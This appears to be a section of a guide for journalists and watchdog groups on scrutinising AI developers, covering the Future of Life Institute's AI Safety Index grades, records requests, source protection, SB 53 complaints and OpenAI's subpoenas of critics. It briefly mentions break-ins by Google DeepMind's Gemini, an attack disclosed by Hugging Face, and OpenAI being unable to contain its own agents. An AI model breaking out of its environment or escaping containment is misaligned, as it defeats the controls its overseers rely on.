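**Legislative hearings can get officials to answer in public.** Cal OES won't release a company's incident report, but anyone can quote what its official told legislators about the Hugging Face attack during the August hearing. Watchdog groups can suggest questions to committee staff before a hearing. Questions about totals, such as how many incident reports Cal OES has received since January, are harder to refuse than questions about one company.

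Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records "to little avail", according to Mission Local. Fortune (2026) reports that after the wiki story, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and that a House Democrat promised hearings if his party won the House. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the party won. From January, Democrats will run the House committees, which can issue subpoenas.

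Journalists and civil society groups can request records related to the ones kept secret. SB 53's exemptions from public records law don't clearly cover an agency's staffing plans, contracts with outside experts, procedures for reviewing reports, or emails with companies about what the law means. A California agency normally has ten days to say whether it has records it can release. It doesn't have to write new ones, so a request should ask for documents that probably exist rather than explanations.

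An American employee who talks to a journalist usually has no whistleblower protection, and a precise question from the journalist can put that employee at risk by showing the company how much the journalist knows. For example, if a journalist asks about a meeting soon after it happened and only five people attended, the company can suspect that one of those five is the source.

Often the safest way for a reporter to use an insider's tip is to find the same fact in a public record or get it from a victim, then ask the company about that evidence. Publishing a leaked document is also risky, because the company may have given each reader a slightly different copy, which could identify the source. Sources should keep conversations with reporters off their work devices and, if possible, see a lawyer first.

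### The AI Safety Index

Few people have time to read nine companies' safety documents, so many rely on scorecards. A prominent one is the *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI. The latest edition came out in July 2026.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities, lets outsiders test a model before release and protects whistleblowers. The indicators fall into six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, deciding individually how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

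The table compares the results with those in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

| | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| **OpenAI** | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| **Google DeepMind** | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| **Meta** | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
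| **Z.ai** | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | −0.24 |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | −0.11 |
| **xAI** | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| **DeepSeek** | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |
| **Mistral** | Not graded | F (0.33) | – |

OpenAI's safety grade fell by 0.03 points, too little to merit a headline. If all seven experts graded every area, each company got 42 grades, and lowering about four of OpenAI's by a single step, such as from B to B−, would produce that fall. The panel also changed between editions, from eight experts to seven with one new member, and the institute added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use. The falls of more than half a point for xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss.

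Existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, was the weakest area. The institute's summary gives the highest grade in this area as C−, but the highest in its own table is D+, so anyone quoting the results should use the table.

The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that it has difficulty telling poor safety from poor transparency. Five of the nine companies answered its 35-question survey. Five also answered in December, which Cumming (2025) called a win for transparency, but xAI has since stopped taking part.

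A scorecard can miss incidents that its panel couldn't have known about, such as the three real break-ins by Google DeepMind's Gemini in May. The institute collected evidence until 3 June, but the company's C for current harms doesn't reflect the break-ins.

Scorecards also overlap. The institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, the group behind the academic scoring of safety frameworks, though its own panel did the grading. A company's poor results in both rankings are therefore not necessarily independent.

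Companies have mostly responded to the index in general terms. After the December edition, OpenAI said it shares its safety frameworks, evaluations and research "to help advance industry standards", according to The American Bazaar. Google DeepMind promised to keep innovating on safety, and xAI sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

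In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers decide how to deploy the models and which safeguards to add. Mistral has a point about safeguards, but that doesn't explain why it hasn't published a full safety framework. A developer that can't take back its weights after release arguably needs a framework more than its competitors do.

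The panel's recommendations are more useful to an investigator than its grades. For example, the panel told OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. A reporter can ask the company whether its leaders have ever overridden the group, and for which model.

### Writing a complaint that a regulator can use

A good complaint does some of the regulator's work. Suppose a large developer in California releases a model on 3 March 2027, and a watchdog group thinks that it skipped a test. The complaint should cover five things:

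1. **The duty.** SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework.
2. **The company's words.** "Before deployment, an independent evaluator will test each new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks." The group gives the version, page and effective date, and attaches a copy.
3. **The dated evidence.** The model report of 3 March describes four cyberattack tests, all by the company's own staff. The group attaches an archived copy of this too.
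4. **The gap.** The framework requires an outside test before deployment, and the company reported none.
5. **The innocent explanation.** The evaluator may have asked the company not to name it, or the company may not count this as a "new" model. The group asked on 10 March, and the company replied a week later that it "works with a range of partners".

The complaint can then name the record that would settle the question, here the evaluator's report and its date. The attorney general can request that record in one letter.

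People tend to skip the fifth step because it seems to weaken their case. But the company's lawyers will raise the innocent explanation anyway, and an official who hears it first from them may wonder what else the complaint left out. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, depended almost entirely on OpenAI's own reading of one condition in its framework.

The group should leave out speculation about the company's motives and complaints about its other products, and state what it doesn't know. In California, a complaint that a company broke its safety framework should go to the attorney general, while Cal OES takes reports of incidents. In Europe, the AI Act gives companies that build on a general-purpose model a formal right to complain to the AI Office. Civil society groups don't have this right, but they can write to the Office or help one of those companies complain.

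Sometimes this exercise shows there is no case. A complaint that Google failed to report the Gemini break-ins under SB 53 would probably fail at the first step, because the break-ins apparently caused neither injury nor catastrophic harm. Investigators would do better to check whether Google's framework makes a promise about how it secures its tests.

### Open companies, funders and subpoenas

Ranking AI developers by how few break-ins they have disclosed favors companies that stay silent. In early September, such a ranking of the large American developers would have put Google ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta only because Google hadn't yet told the public about the Gemini incident. It is fairer to record who revealed each incident and how long the company had known about it. A company that promptly announces its own failure should get some credit for that, even in a critical story.

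Critics have interests too. Elon Musk was an early supporter of the Future of Life Institute, and his company xAI competes with most of the others in the index. The panel gave xAI an F, so there is no sign that his support helped it. The panelists' views probably matter more than Musk's support. Axios points out that several of them have significant concerns about advanced AI. One of these, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. The institute says it chose graders without conflicts of interest, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether any one grader was unusually harsh. Publishing the range of grades for each company would help.

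Encode has also been in a legal dispute with OpenAI, one of the companies that Revanur grades. In August 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk over its governance and restructuring, OpenAI subpoenaed some of its most vocal critics, including Encode and the Midas Project, the watchdog group that later complained about GPT-5.3-Codex.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics during negotiations over SB 53, Mint reports. He said Musk did not fund Encode. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said someone came to his door in Oklahoma with a demand for every document about OpenAI's governance and investors. He said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

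Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with third parties that had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He posted an excerpt from the subpoena that he said showed every document OpenAI had requested. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great".

A company in court with a rival can reasonably ask whether the rival is paying its critics. But if Johnston's description is accurate, OpenAI demanded much more than it needed to answer that question, since it could have learned about his funding from a few financial records. A list of the former employees who talk to a watchdog group would be useful to OpenAI whether or not Musk was involved.

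Small groups should plan for a subpoena before they publish anything critical. They should find a lawyer, keep sources' names out of email and decide in advance how long to keep records, because deleting them after a subpoena arrives can be illegal. California's shield law lets journalists refuse to name their sources without being held in contempt of court, but an advocacy group may not qualify.

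### Has outside pressure changed anything?

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after media reports about its non-disparagement terms, according to the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

Anthropic also responded to criticism of its draft federal AI law. Wiblin writes that the draft, which the company had been circulating privately, would have overridden most of the main state laws. After it leaked and critics attacked it, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part, and its chief executive admitted that the company could have handled things better. As Wiblin describes the concession, states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but Anthropic had not agreed to let them stop a dangerous model.

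In the Gemini case, the Journal got Google to confirm the break-ins, but its reporting can't be credited with the fix, because Irregular says it had resolved all the known issues on its side weeks earlier.

Wiblin thinks pressure works partly because companies fear that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys" and leave. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers, although he is arguing for more such pressure. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", but outsiders can't check this.

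The institute gave all three of the highest-scoring companies slightly lower scores in July than in December. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds.

So far, outside pressure has mostly led companies to make small concessions, such as publishing a policy, confirming an incident or redrafting a clause. A possible exception is OpenAI's brief pause in some of its training in August, a few weeks after Hugging Face made the attack public. The publicity may have contributed, but OpenAI had also just discovered that it couldn't contain its own agents, which was reason enough to pause.
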